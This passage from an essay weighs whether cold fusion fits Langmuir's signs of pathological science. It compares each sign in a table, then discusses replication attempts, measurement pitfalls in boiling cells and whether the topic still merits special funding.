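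Another warning sign is an effect that shrinks as controls improve. The American chemist Irving Langmuir drew on such cases in a 1953 talk about what he called pathological science, in which honest researchers fool themselves. Ball notes in *Has the case for fusion gone cold* that many people now see cold fusion as a classic example. The table compares cold fusion with Langmuir's six signs of pathological science.

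| Langmuir's sign | Cold fusion |
|---|---|
| The size of the effect hardly depends on the strength of its cause | Unclear; some report a threshold in the loading |
| The effect is close to the limit of detection | Often |
| Claims of great accuracy | Sometimes; one French team put its error at 1% or less |
| Fantastic theories contrary to experience | It would need a new nuclear process |
| Ad hoc excuses in answer to criticism | Common, though the point about loading may be right |
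| Support rises, then fades away | It faded after 1989, then partly recovered |

These signs are a reason to check more carefully, but they can't show whether an effect is real. Continental drift also seemed to contradict physics, and it was later accepted. The sixth sign is especially weak evidence, because a reputation trap would make support fade even if the effect were real.

According to Messinger and colleagues, the French team in the table made the only exact replication of the original experiment. It reported excess heat of 0–5% at low temperatures and up to 150% at boiling. But heat is hardest to measure in a boiling cell, where steam can carry off droplets that are then counted as evaporation. Others still report excess heat, for example from nickel-copper films in *Measurement of radiant spectrum for excess heat generation* (2025). The useful next step would be for an independent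 laboratory to test the same films with its own instruments.

The returns from researching the original claim, that electrolysis produces useful nuclear heat, have clearly fallen. Google's careful search found nothing, and the work that succeeded needed ion beams and had a different aim. A credence well below 1% in the original claim seems right, and that no longer justifies special funding. Fusion in metals under ion beams is a separate hypothesis with repeatable results, and it can compete for funding on its own merits. Berkeley Lab says its team plans to try more materials.

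People can still work on cold fusion at their own expense after the special funding ends, and one cell that reliably made heat in a sceptic's laboratory would be enough to reopen the question. For that to happen, some sceptic must be able to host the test without losing her reputation.
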